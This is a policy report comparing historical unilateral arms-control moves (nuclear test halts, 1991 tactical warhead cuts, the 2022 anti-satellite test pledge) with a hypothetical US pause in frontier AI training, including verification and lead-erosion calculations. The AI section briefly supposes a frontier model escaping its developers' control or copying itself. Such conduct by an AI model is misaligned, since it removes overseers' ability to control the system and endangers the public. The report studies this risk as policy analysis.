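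Russia nonetheless has only a fraction of the tactical arsenal it inherited. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 1,480 tactical warheads and the United States roughly 200. American government estimates of the Russian total have ranged from 1,000 to 2,000. Even the higher figure is more than 90% below the 22,000 of 1991. Age and shortage of money would have reduced the arsenal anyway, so the initiatives don't account for the whole decline.

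The Americans whom Koch interviewed all considered the initiatives a success, despite their doubts about Russian compliance. They had been ready to make the American cuts alone and regarded any Soviet reduction as a bonus. They were judging their own work, but their argument is reasonable, since a state willing to cut alone loses little if its rival delivers only most of what it promised. Many Russian officials reportedly see the initiatives as an unpleasant reminder of their country's weakness at the time, which is a poor basis for a lasting promise.

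The United States has since begun to undo part of its own package. It kept its nuclear Tomahawks in storage until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review then proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, partly to answer Russia's larger tactical arsenal. President Biden tried to cancel the missile, but Congress continued to fund it and in December 2023 required the Navy to have it in service by 2034. In 2025 Congress added $2 billion to speed up the work. That December President Trump announced a new class of battleship that would also carry the missile. American surface ships would then have nuclear weapons for the first time since 1992.

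Attempts to repeat the 1991 method have had little success. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed informal cuts to Vladimir Putin, citing his father's example, but Putin wanted a treaty, so the two governments agreed on a very short one. In 2013 Russia rejected Obama's suggestion of a joint declaration to cut long-range warheads by a third. By then the US Senate had required the president to seek negotiated and verifiable limits on tactical weapons.

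Russia made a similar offer in September 2025. Putin said that his country would keep to the central limits of New START, including the ceiling of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, provided the United States did the same. Washington did not formally agree, but in March 2026 Dmitry Stefanovich, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thought that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. Unlike Bush's cuts, the offer was conditional and did not involve destroying anything. It also cost Russia little, because the country would have struggled to pay for a larger arsenal during the war in Ukraine. Satellite images show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads sit on each missile, and inspectors had not visited since 2020. Either country could therefore exceed the limit undetected for some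 time by taking warheads out of storage.

### Would inspections have made a difference?

Gorbachev proposed in October 1991 that the two countries negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Sokov and Potter report that the United States was not prepared to do so, and within three months the Soviet Union had dissolved. Washington's later complaints about Russian secrecy are fair, but it had passed up an early chance to reduce that secrecy.

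Inspection would have been difficult but possible. In 1989 Soviet and American scientists aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea detected the warhead on a cruise missile by its radiation. Inspectors could have checked ships this way, if both navies had let them aboard. Counting warheads in bunkers and watching their destruction would have been much more intrusive, and neither government was used to showing foreigners how it built its bombs.

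Both countries met the December 2001 deadline for START, which had inspectors, but were late with the tactical cuts, which had none. This is weak evidence that inspectors made the difference, because START counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which are easier to see and destroy than warheads, and did not require either side to dismantle any warheads.

The best evidence of whether Russia carried out the cuts would be the records of its defence ministry's warhead custodians. They should show how many tactical warheads of each type existed in October 1991 and how many remained in 2007, and the dismantling plants' logs would provide a check. If the records showed that Russia had destroyed all its artillery shells and old missile warheads, as Verkhovtsev said, cuts of this kind could evidently go ahead without inspectors when the owner no longer wants the weapons. If they showed that Russia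 had secretly kept thousands of warheads, the sceptics would have been right. If Russia had fallen short only on stored warheads, while complying fully on submarines and missiles that American satellites could see, that would suggest that being watched had made the difference.

Inspections might also have changed how the United States behaved later. If American planners wanted the new cruise missile because they did not know how many warheads Russia had, an agreed count might have made it unnecessary. But every serious estimate put Russia's tactical arsenal at several times the size of the American one, and a count would have confirmed that gap without closing it. The planning papers behind the 2018 review should show whether its drafters were worried mainly about the uncertainty or about the gap.

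## The 2022 anti-satellite test pledge: a cheap promise and a divided response

The American pledge of April 2022 was the easiest of the three moves to check, because a destroyed satellite is hard to hide, and it required the least sacrifice. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has promised not to do it again.

### Why a test harms everyone in orbit

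A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second. When a missile breaks it up, the fragments keep circling the Earth at roughly that speed, on paths that cross those of other satellites, and may hit one at 10 kilometres a second or more. At 10 kilometres a second, a one-kilogram fragment carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT releases.

The altitude of an anti-satellite test largely determines how long its debris remains a danger. Thin air drags low fragments down within months, but fragments at 800 kilometres can stay up for decades. China's test in January 2007 destroyed a weather satellite at about 860 kilometres. It created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). Russia's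 test in November 2021, at a little over half that height, created more than 1,800. India's test in 2019 hit a much lower target and produced hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece was left by April 2022, according to Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022).

The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counted 2,773 pieces of debris still in orbit from all anti-satellite tests by the four countries. Most of these must come from the single Chinese test.

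Debris from an anti-satellite test threatens the country that conducted it as well as its rivals. Two of the seven people aboard the International Space Station during the Russian test were Russian. The station had to move to avoid debris from that test the following June. Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, said the test had endangered American, European, Russian and Chinese crews.

A country therefore has some reason to give up these tests even if its rivals continue. The country that depends most on satellites benefits most, and in 2022 that was the United States. Countries had much less reason to give up nuclear tests alone. During its pause in 1985 and 1986, the Soviet Union went without knowledge that the United States kept gaining from its own tests.

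### What the pledge covers

In the White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing*, the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The promise covers only testing, and only tests that are destructive and use direct-ascent missiles.

The pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. The United States may still develop, build and own these missiles, and may fire them at an enemy's satellites in a war. It may also test them by firing at an empty point in space, as Russia did several times with its Nudol missile before hitting a real satellite in 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022). The pledge does not cover weapons already in orbit, lasers, jamming or cyberattacks.

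Even the word "testing" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the pledge covers a shot like the one in February 2008, when the United States shot down one of its own failed spy satellites with a ship-based missile. The government said it wanted to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but many foreign observers thought it also wanted to show what the missile could do.

The missile used in 2008 was a modified missile defence interceptor, and the two kinds of weapon have most of their technology in common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: a missile can lift its payload straight up to about half its maximum range. This follows from school physics if one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. A missile launched at speed v travels furthest at an angle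 of 45 degrees:

maximum range = v² / g

maximum height, fired straight up = v² / 2g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. An interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could therefore reach satellites up to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres, which includes much of low orbit.

A satellite can also be an easier target than a missile. It follows a predictable path and can't manoeuvre much, whereas a missile may arrive without warning among decoys. Intercepting missiles, which the pledge allows, therefore lets American crews keep practising many of the skills they would need to hit a satellite. A country without missile defences would give up more by making the same promise.

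### What the United States gave up

The United States first destroyed a satellite with a missile on 13 September 1985, when an F-15 fighter flying over California fired at an American satellite about 550 kilometres up. Defense Daily's *U.S. Emphasizes Focus on “Responsible Behavior” in Space* reports that the Air Force never put that missile into production. By the time of the 2022 pledge, the United States had gone 14 years without another shot after the one in 2008. Panda and Silverstein concluded that the pledge "largely codifies what had already been de facto U.S. policy".

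The Pentagon does not seem to have minded giving up the tests. According to the Secure World Foundation, which favours the pledge, the Defense Department strongly supported it. The best evidence for this is that in July 2021, before the announcement, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, had already told the department to limit long-lived debris in its space operations. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, gave a military reason in January 2024, when he warned that a destructive war in space would endanger the satellites American forces need to win on the ground.

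The weapon also has drawbacks for anyone who might use it. Everyone can see who fired it, and nobody can undo or control the damage. As armed forces spread their work across large networks of small satellites, they lose less when an enemy destroys one. A country that wants to disable a satellite can often jam it instead.

Panda and Silverstein expected American critics to object that Russia and China were unlikely to follow and that Washington should have kept its options open. The first objection was right. The second is unclear, because the pledge's wording kept most of the options the government had earlier tried to protect. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, recalls that the United States had long resisted binding limits on anti-satellite weapons for fear that they might restrict missile defences on the ground or, one day, interceptors in orbit. The pledge restricts neither,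 except that it rules out firing a ground-based interceptor at a satellite in a test.

The United States did give up the chance to test a new missile on a real satellite and to impress rivals by doing so. Some officials later regretted American restraint in space more generally. On 5 December 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States and its allies had held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would too. He argued that rivals had kept testing and that at some point it became "irresponsible" not to prepare (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*). Meink was not talking about the pledge in particular, and in these remarks he did not call for blowing up satellites.

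The pledge required the United States to give up almost nothing. A government preparing to fight in space could have made it as readily as one hoping to keep the peace, so Moscow and Beijing had no reason to think better of American intentions.

The White House made the pledge mainly to establish a norm, rather than to reassure. It wanted enough countries to make the same promise that any future test would look disgraceful. In Fearon's terms, the pledge ties the government's hands but sinks few costs. The United States has called such tests "reckless and irresponsible", so it would embarrass itself in front of its allies if it carried one out. That penalty is modest, and a president who cares little for allied opinion would hardly feel it.

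### The reply from Moscow and Beijing

Russia, China and five other countries responded jointly in October 2022. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022) calls the idea "a step in the right direction, although insufficient". The seven governments objected that a country could make the promise and still develop the missiles, test them without hitting anything and use them in war. They argued that because no country would have to scrap its existing missiles, those that had them would keep an advantage and developing countries would face discrimination. They also complained that the initiative did not define an anti-satellite missile or a test, and had no system of verification.

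Most of this is accurate, but the complaint about advantage is less convincing from Russia and China, because both had already tested and would have kept the same advantage as the United States. It makes more sense from a country such as Iran, which also voted against the idea and had never destroyed a satellite.

The complaint about verification is weaker. The State Department, quoted by Kimball, calls the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". That is right for the narrow promise Washington made, because several governments and private companies track debris. Verification would be a serious problem only for the wider ban that Russia and China want, because it is hard to inspect orbiting satellites for weapons.

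The joint statement calls for a treaty that would ban placing weapons in space or using force against objects there. Russia and China have promoted a draft of such a treaty for years. The United States objects that the draft does not properly define a weapon in space, overlooks some threats and lacks strong verification (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). Each side has accused the other of offering a ban with poor definitions and no way to check it.

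Russia's and China's preferences also fit their military interests. The draft treaty would block interceptors in orbit, which they feared the United States might build as part of a missile shield, but would let countries develop and test ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The American proposal does nearly the reverse. Both would do some good, but in 2022 each would have restricted its sponsors less than their rivals.

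### The vote and the count of pledges

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution calling on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. North Korea and Venezuela, which had signed the joint statement, did not vote. In committee the month before, opponents had argued that the United States already had the weapon, so a test ban would do little to prevent an arms race (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022).

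India abstained, as did Pakistan, which considered the text "piecemeal". India is the most interesting case because it had tested a missile in 2019 and had much better relations with Washington than Russia or China did. It may have wanted to keep the option of another test, since its only success was against a low target. It may also have been reluctant to accept rules from countries that had finished their own tests. Either reason would suggest that India would have given up more than the United States by making the promise.

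Well over a hundred governments voted for the resolution without making the commitment themselves. In 2024 the United States counted 38 countries, itself included, that had made it, and the Secure World Foundation counted the same number in January 2025. Most of them were members of the European Union, all 27 of which had committed by August 2023, according to SpaceNews. Apart from the United States, none of the 38 had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and most had no means of doing so.

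In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson notes that 54 companies from 17 countries have also endorsed the pledge, many of them worried about what debris could cost them. These companies can't stop an army from testing, but their support gives legislators and ministries a commercial reason to object.

Erickson also points out that Washington put its pledge to the General Assembly only once. Every year since 2014, Russia has reintroduced its own pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, and two more countries joined that pledge in 2025. Repeating the resolution gives governments an annual occasion to sign up, though it doesn't make the promise any more sincere.

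### Does Washington still hold to it?

The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, but its support has weakened. In June 2025 an American delegate called on all states to refrain from destructive direct-ascent tests (Vikmanis, *U.S. Statement*, 2025), which suggests that the United States was not planning one. But the delegate did not repeat the United States' own promise to refrain.

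On 24 October 2025, Bencini (2025), speaking for Italy in a UN committee, saw "a concrete opportunity" to turn the pledge from a political commitment into a treaty (*Cluster III*). The United States (2025), which had started the pledge, did not mention it in its statement to the same committee that day. It said it wanted non-binding measures "without constraining innovation and freedom to operate in outer space". Without American support, Italy's treaty would mostly bind countries that have never tested anti-satellite missiles.

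UN delegates are still discussing the test ban in a working group on preventing an arms race in space, which is due to run until 2028. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026), a brief for the group's July 2026 session, offered delegates a one-sentence test ban and listed the American moratorium among its precedents. Some delegates in July suggested making the ban legally binding. Others, according to the Federation of American Scientists, repeated that it was too narrow because it did not cover development, use or weapons based in space.

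Both sides were also moving towards the weapons the pledge leaves out. President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence programme includes interceptors in orbit. On 14 September 2026 Meink disclosed that the United States already had weapons in orbit, the first time an American official had said so publicly (Smith, 2026, *Meink*). In late October a Chinese satellite fired a projectile towards a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said the launch from the ground was meant to disguise the test, so the missile may not have been a target.

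China could have joined the American pledge and carried out this test without breaking it, because the weapon came from orbit. The test is harder to reconcile with China's own campaign to keep weapons out of space. Asked about the test, Trump replied, "We test weapons in space," but neither he nor Meink said what kind.

No destructive direct-ascent test is known to have taken place since Russia's in November 2021. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report, which covers events through February 2026, lists none among the year's main developments. A secret test is unlikely because the debris would reveal it. The United States therefore appears to have kept its promise, although it has said less and less about it.

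### The Soviet moratorium of 1983

The Soviet Union had made a similar pledge almost forty years earlier. On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a group of American senators, whose report the National Security Archive holds, that his country would not be "the first to put into outer space any type of anti-satellite weapon". In the text that Moscow sent to the United Nations, he called this a unilateral moratorium, which would last as long as other countries also refrained.

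The wording was odd, because the Soviet Union had been launching such weapons since 1968. Its interceptor went into orbit, manoeuvred towards a target and exploded nearby. *Violating SALT*, a critical American account published by the Heritage Foundation in 1984, reports that Moscow had tested it at least 18 times and also had lasers and nuclear-armed missiles that it could use against satellites. Like the American pledge of 2022, Andropov's halt came from a country that had already shown its weapon worked and had other ways to attack satellites.

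NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov’s space vow cautiously welcomed* reported that Western military experts thought Andropov had timed his offer to coincide with upcoming American flight tests of a missile to be launched from F-15s. White House staff had explained an earlier Soviet draft treaty in much the same way. One of them wrote in a memorandum, now held by the Reagan Library, that Moscow typically sought arms control "when they see us forging ahead".

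The Americans had also proposed a halt when it suited them. President Carter offered one in 1978, when the Soviet Union had a working interceptor and the United States was testing nothing comparable. The two governments held talks in 1978 and 1979 but agreed on nothing, and the Soviet tests resumed. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* is therefore too harsh in saying that Moscow did not respond and kept testing.

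Even so, Andropov's offer found support in America. Pike (1983), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, urged Washington to accept a moratorium before the American missile was ready. The missile was small enough to make verification extremely difficult later, because inspectors can't easily tell how many fighters might carry one. They can see whether anyone has tested it in space.

On 23 May 1984 the House voted to bar tests of the American weapon in space. Congress as a whole did not go that far, and the Air Force destroyed its satellite in September 1985. That December Congress banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. The Air Force aimed its next two missiles at stars, whose heat the guidance system could follow. Moscow had not resumed testing after the American shot. In April 1986 it threatened to do so if the United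 States hit another target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. Congress renewed its ban, and in 1988 the Pentagon cancelled the missile, which by then was also late and far over budget.

Andropov's moratorium therefore led to a legal limit on the rival's tests within 28 months, which the American pledge has not done in more than four years. This can't have been because Andropov gave up more than the United States did. His moratorium looks like one of the diplomatic and propaganda measures that Podvig (2013) calls the most visible part of the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plans.

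Two differences matter more. First, the American missile was still in development, so a ban could stop tests that the Air Force needed. By 2022 Russia and China had already hit satellites in tests. Second, Congress controlled the money, and many members disliked the weapon for other reasons, including its cost and its connection with "Star Wars". The Soviet halt gave them a condition to write into law. The Russian and Chinese legislatures cannot refuse to fund a missile in response to an American halt.

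### Has the pledge prevented any tests?

Countries destroyed satellites with missiles only five times from 1985 to 2021, so a few years without a test prove little. If tests came at random at a steady average rate, the chance of none in a given period would be e^(−n), where n is the number expected in that period. The table applies this formula to the 4.6 years between the pledge and early December 2026.

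| Past record used | Tests expected in 4.6 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985–2021: 2 tests | 0.25 | 78% |
| All countries, 1985–2021: 5 tests | 0.63 | 53% |
| All countries, 2007–2021: 4 tests | 1.2 | 29% |

Five events are too few for a precise estimate, and starting the count in 2007, a year with a test, makes the rate look higher. Even so, the last row gives an almost three in ten chance of a quiet period even without a pledge. At that rate, the chance would fall below 5% only if there were no test until about the middle of 2033. Such a long gap would suggest that something had changed, but it wouldn't show that the pledge was the cause.

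There are other good explanations. The United States held back from testing for 14 years before its pledge, and China held back for 15 years after the test that caused most of the debris. Russia may have learned what it needed from its 2021 test. All three countries also now have more satellites to lose. China is filling low orbit with commercial and military satellites that debris from its own tests could hit.

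The evidence from the 1980s is much better because the Air Force was developing a missile and planned to test it, and Congress stopped those tests by law. The equivalent for the 2022 pledge would be evidence that the promise led officials to reject an American plan or request to hit a satellite. If the Pentagon's files contain no such plan or request, the pledge probably prevented no American tests.

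The most useful foreign evidence may come from China. The Secure World Foundation mentions reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor, which its designers would presumably like to test against a real satellite. If China only ever fires it at empty points in space, lack of need becomes a less convincing explanation for not destroying satellites. Researchers would then need Chinese records to learn whether the leadership was worried about foreign condemnation, which the pledge was supposed to increase, or about China's own satellites.

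The pledge would be harder to keep if Russia or China destroyed another satellite and American commanders asked to respond in kind. Rivals could then see the United States give something up to keep its promise, which they could not in 2022.

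## How far the three cases apply to an AI pause

No government has yet halted frontier AI training, so any comparison has to use an imagined case. Suppose the United States ordered its companies to stop training new frontier models for six months but allowed them to keep selling existing ones, and invited China to pause training too.

| | Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | American tactical warheads, 1991 | American satellite tests, 2022 | American frontier training |
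|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gives up | Experiments on warheads | Existing weapons and bargaining power | A test it last carried out 14 years earlier | New models, and the income and research they would bring |
| How much it still needs it | Moderately | Very little | Very little | A great deal |
| What the rival can see | All but very small explosions | Withdrawn launchers, but not stored warheads | Almost any breach | Data centres, but not what they compute |
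| Time to resume | Weeks | Years for destroyed warheads, much less for stored ones | Weeks or months | Days |
| Who must obey | A weapons ministry and the armed forces | The armed forces | The armed forces | Competing private companies |

### What Washington would give up

The moves of 1991 and 2022 are poor guides to what the United States would lose in an AI pause, because it could easily spare what it gave up then, whereas American AI companies depend on training new models. The Soviet test halt is a closer comparison, because Soviet designers still had work to do, but the Soviet Union kept a huge arsenal that stayed as dangerous as before. An AI model becomes outdated much faster than a warhead, and customers would start to leave an American company as soon as a Chinese competitor offered something better.

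How much the United States would lose on balance by pausing alone depends on how dangerous the next models are. If a frontier model could escape its developers' control, the United States could protect itself by stopping alone, because American laboratories would probably build such a model first. A country that stops testing anti-satellite missiles similarly protects its own satellites from the debris. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that neither government benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or speed up the development of their successors. A president who accepted this would see a halt partly as self-protection, while one who thought the danger remote would see only the loss, much as Reagan did with nuclear tests.

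Bush could order the Navy to unload its warheads, but a president would probably need a new law or a disputed use of emergency powers to stop private companies from training models. Companies could sue, or try to move the work to data centres abroad. Beijing would have to consider that an American judge might end the pause even if the president wanted to keep it. But a president who had pushed a law through Congress would be embarrassed to abandon it, so the legal difficulty could also make the promise more believable.

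The halt would be very easy to reverse. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run and can restart it from the last saved copy. During a pause, the companies would also keep receiving chips they had already ordered, and their researchers would keep having ideas. When training resumed, they might move faster than before and recover some of the lost time. The United States would therefore give up less by pausing, and Chinese officials would have reason to count the pause as a smaller sacrifice.

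### Could Beijing see training stop?

An underground nuclear explosion of one kiloton releases about 4.2 trillion joules. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses that much energy every 12 hours, so a long training run consumes far more than a small nuclear test releases. The bomb is easier to detect because it releases its energy in a fraction of a second and sends a shock through the rock, which seismometers in other countries can record. The data centre gives off its energy as heat over weeks or months of training, and it gives off the same kind of heat when it answers customers' questions.

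Outsiders can already learn a good deal about data centers. The research group Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers project in 2025. It uses satellite images and public permits to follow the construction of the largest sites, and estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. Chinese analysts could do the same to see whether work on a new site had stopped, and infrared images might show whether an existing site was running. But in the imagined pause the companies keep serving customers, so most sites would stay warm.

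Electricity use is a better clue. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Esha Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how tens of thousands of chips in a large training job work in step, alternating between calculating and exchanging results. They use much more power while calculating, so the whole site's demand swings up and down. A meter on the site's power supply could pick up this pattern. But the swings can damage the grid, so the paper recommends removing them with a mixture of software, changes to the chips and energy storage. A company that followed this advice for ordinary engineering reasons would also hide its training.

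Some training never had such a clear pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and software rewards the good ones. Producing those answers uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Researchers can also improve later models by running many small experiments, none of which looks like a frontier run. Lifland's group estimated that delaying only the first stage of training would hardly slow a company down. So a foreign observer who confirmed that the big runs had stopped would still have missed most of the work that improves models.

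Inspectors inside the data centres could learn much more. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods. But many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a state determined to cheat, so most would be unavailable for an American pause ordered this winter.

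The plan that Lifland calls Plan S relies more on controlling hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that countries track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. Tracking would have to be very thorough. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies own 10 million advanced chips and a frontier run needs 200,000 of them. Inspectors who accounted for 97% of the chips would still miss 300,000, enough for a secret run. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the American seismologists only had to watch the ground around a known test site.

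Both studies assume an agreement, but the United States could open its own data centres without one, as it opened a former biological weapons facility after 1969. This would be riskier than opening an empty laboratory, because Chinese inspectors might learn trade secrets or find a way to steal a model's weights. The companies would also object. A private group could inspect the sites instead, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did in Kazakhstan. Washington could also switch off a few of the largest sites. Chinese satellites could confirm that those had gone cold, and every idle week would cost a great deal of money. But training could continue elsewhere with less computing power.

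Employees would be another source of evidence. Thousands would know about the order, and some would probably tell journalists if their company ignored it. A small government project with security-cleared staff would be less likely to leak. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei supports could check a company's conduct, but Wagman points out that this leaves open how Beijing would know that an American laboratory had not continued in secret.

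Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow down specified work when those signs appear. The United States could publish such a list for its own companies without waiting for China. The promise would require little sacrifice until a warning sign appeared, so before then it would be weak evidence of American intentions, but Chinese observers would at least have something definite to check.

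### How much of the lead a pause uses up

A country's lead in AI is the time its rival would need to catch up if the leader stood still and the rival moved at the leader's usual speed. If the leader starts L months ahead, pauses for P months, and the rival advances at a fraction r of the leader's usual pace, then:

remaining lead = L − (r × P)

If the leader is 9 months ahead, the rival moves at 0.7 of the leader's pace and the leader pauses for 6 months, it resumes with a lead of 9 − (0.7 × 6) = 4.8 months. If it had carried on, it would have gained 6 months of progress while the rival gained 4.2, and its lead would have grown to 10.8 months. The pause therefore leaves the lead 6 months shorter than it would have been, however slow the rival is.

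In this example the rival needs 9 / 0.7, or about 13 months, to reach the point where the leader stopped. Until then, nobody trains a model beyond that point. A six-month American pause would therefore delay the most advanced AI in the world by up to six months even if China ignored it. The Soviet test halt caused no such delay, because the Americans were already as advanced and kept testing. After about 13 months, Chinese laboratories would be advancing the frontier, and extending the American pause would add less delay.

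The answer depends heavily on the starting figures, and estimates vary. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a performance gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. If the leader's score rises by 1% a month, a 2.7% gap is less than three months, but at half that rate it is more than five. Both comparisons also leave out models that companies have trained but not released.

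China's pace is even harder to estimate. If the gap has stayed around seven months for years, Chinese laboratories must have been moving about as fast as American ones, which makes r close to 1. If progress simply followed computing power, r would be much lower, at 0.2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers and is now well over a year old, but the imbalance was large. The table shows the lead, in months, that remains after a six-month pause.

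| Starting lead | Rival at 0.2 of leader's pace | Rival at 0.7 | Rival at full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 7 months | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 14 months | 12.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Chinese laboratories have evidently kept up better than their computing power suggests, so the right-hand columns are probably the safer guide for a short pause. With Epoch's average gap and equal pace, the United States would have one month of lead left. Their pace might also rise during the pause as AI takes over more of the research. If it doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 after three months, a nine-month lead would shrink to 2.7 months instead of 4.8.

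### When the rival learns by copying

Chinese laboratories may have kept up partly by learning from American models. Days before Amodei's September essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used distillation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

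Copying helps less as the gap closes. A simple way to include this is to give the rival a fixed pace of its own, a, plus an extra amount that grows with the gap:

rival's pace = a + (k × gap)

Suppose the rival would manage 0.4 of the leader's pace alone, and k is 1/30. At a gap of nine months, copying adds 0.3, so the total is 0.7, as in the earlier example. But the pace now falls as the gap closes. If the leader stands still, the gap after t months is:

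gap = (L + a/k) × e^(−kt) − a/k

Copying makes a short pause only slightly safer, but a long one considerably safer. After six months, the lead is 5.2 months with copying and 4.8 without. After a year, it is 2.1 months with copying and 0.6 without. With copying, the rival catches up after about 17 months instead of 13, and from then on it can advance at only 0.4 of the leader's old pace.

The formula assumes that the rival can keep copying during the pause, which is plausible if American companies go on selling access to their models. If Washington cut off all copying on the day the pause began, the rival would fall back to 0.4 at once, and the leader would still be 6.6 months ahead after six months. This would protect the American lead better than shortening the pause by two months. But Chinese officials would also see the United States close off one of their ways to catch up right after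 offering mutual restraint.

### A lead large enough to spare

If a country is 14 months ahead and its rival moves at 0.7 times its pace, it can pause for six months and keep a lead of almost ten months. Its government could defend that to voters, but it could also make the same offer if it meant to win the race, since it would still be ahead afterwards. A country only four months ahead would lose its whole lead in the same pause. That loss would make the pause hard for a rival to dismiss as a trick, but it is also why few governments would agree to it.

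Adjusting the length of the pause can compensate for part of this. If the rival moves at 0.7 of the leader's pace, a country with a 14-month lead would give up half of it by pausing for ten months, while a country with a four-month lead would give up half in less than three. Washington could therefore pause for longer when its lead is larger, and Beijing could judge the pause by how much of the lead it used up.

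But Beijing would need a rough idea of how large the lead was. Chinese laboratories can compare their models with those that American companies have released, and during a long pause they would see the gap shrink. If they overtook the best American products and the companies still did not respond, that would be clear evidence of restraint, of a kind the Soviet halt never gave Washington. The evidence would be weaker if Chinese officials believed that the Americans had much better unreleased models. Letting outsiders test those models would help, but it might also show that the American lead was larger than anyone had thought, and the pause therefore less of a sacrifice.

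### How China read the September calls

China's foreign ministry gave its first official response on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". This is a little more pointed, because it accuses someone of promoting a story about a threat. Guo did not specify whether the threat was AI or China.

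Guo's answer was noticeably different the next day, when a reporter asked him how China assessed the risks of AI. He said that China took those risks seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said that no single country or company could find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports that Chinese authorities had released a new version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on the 14th. Castillo and Chan note that at about this time the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks.

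Officials in Beijing thus objected to the American warnings but accepted that AI could get out of control. This is more encouraging for a pause than the first answer alone, because Lifland's plan requires Chinese officials to believe that Washington takes the danger seriously, and officials who already see a danger would find that easier to believe.

A harsher remark attributed to the commerce ministry is doubtful evidence. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But Castillo and Chan report that the ministry complained about an American AI monopoly in reply to the accusations of distillation, which came before the essay.

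By the end of September, China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither government had offered to slow down AI development, and Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit that produced these agreements brought no major breakthroughs.

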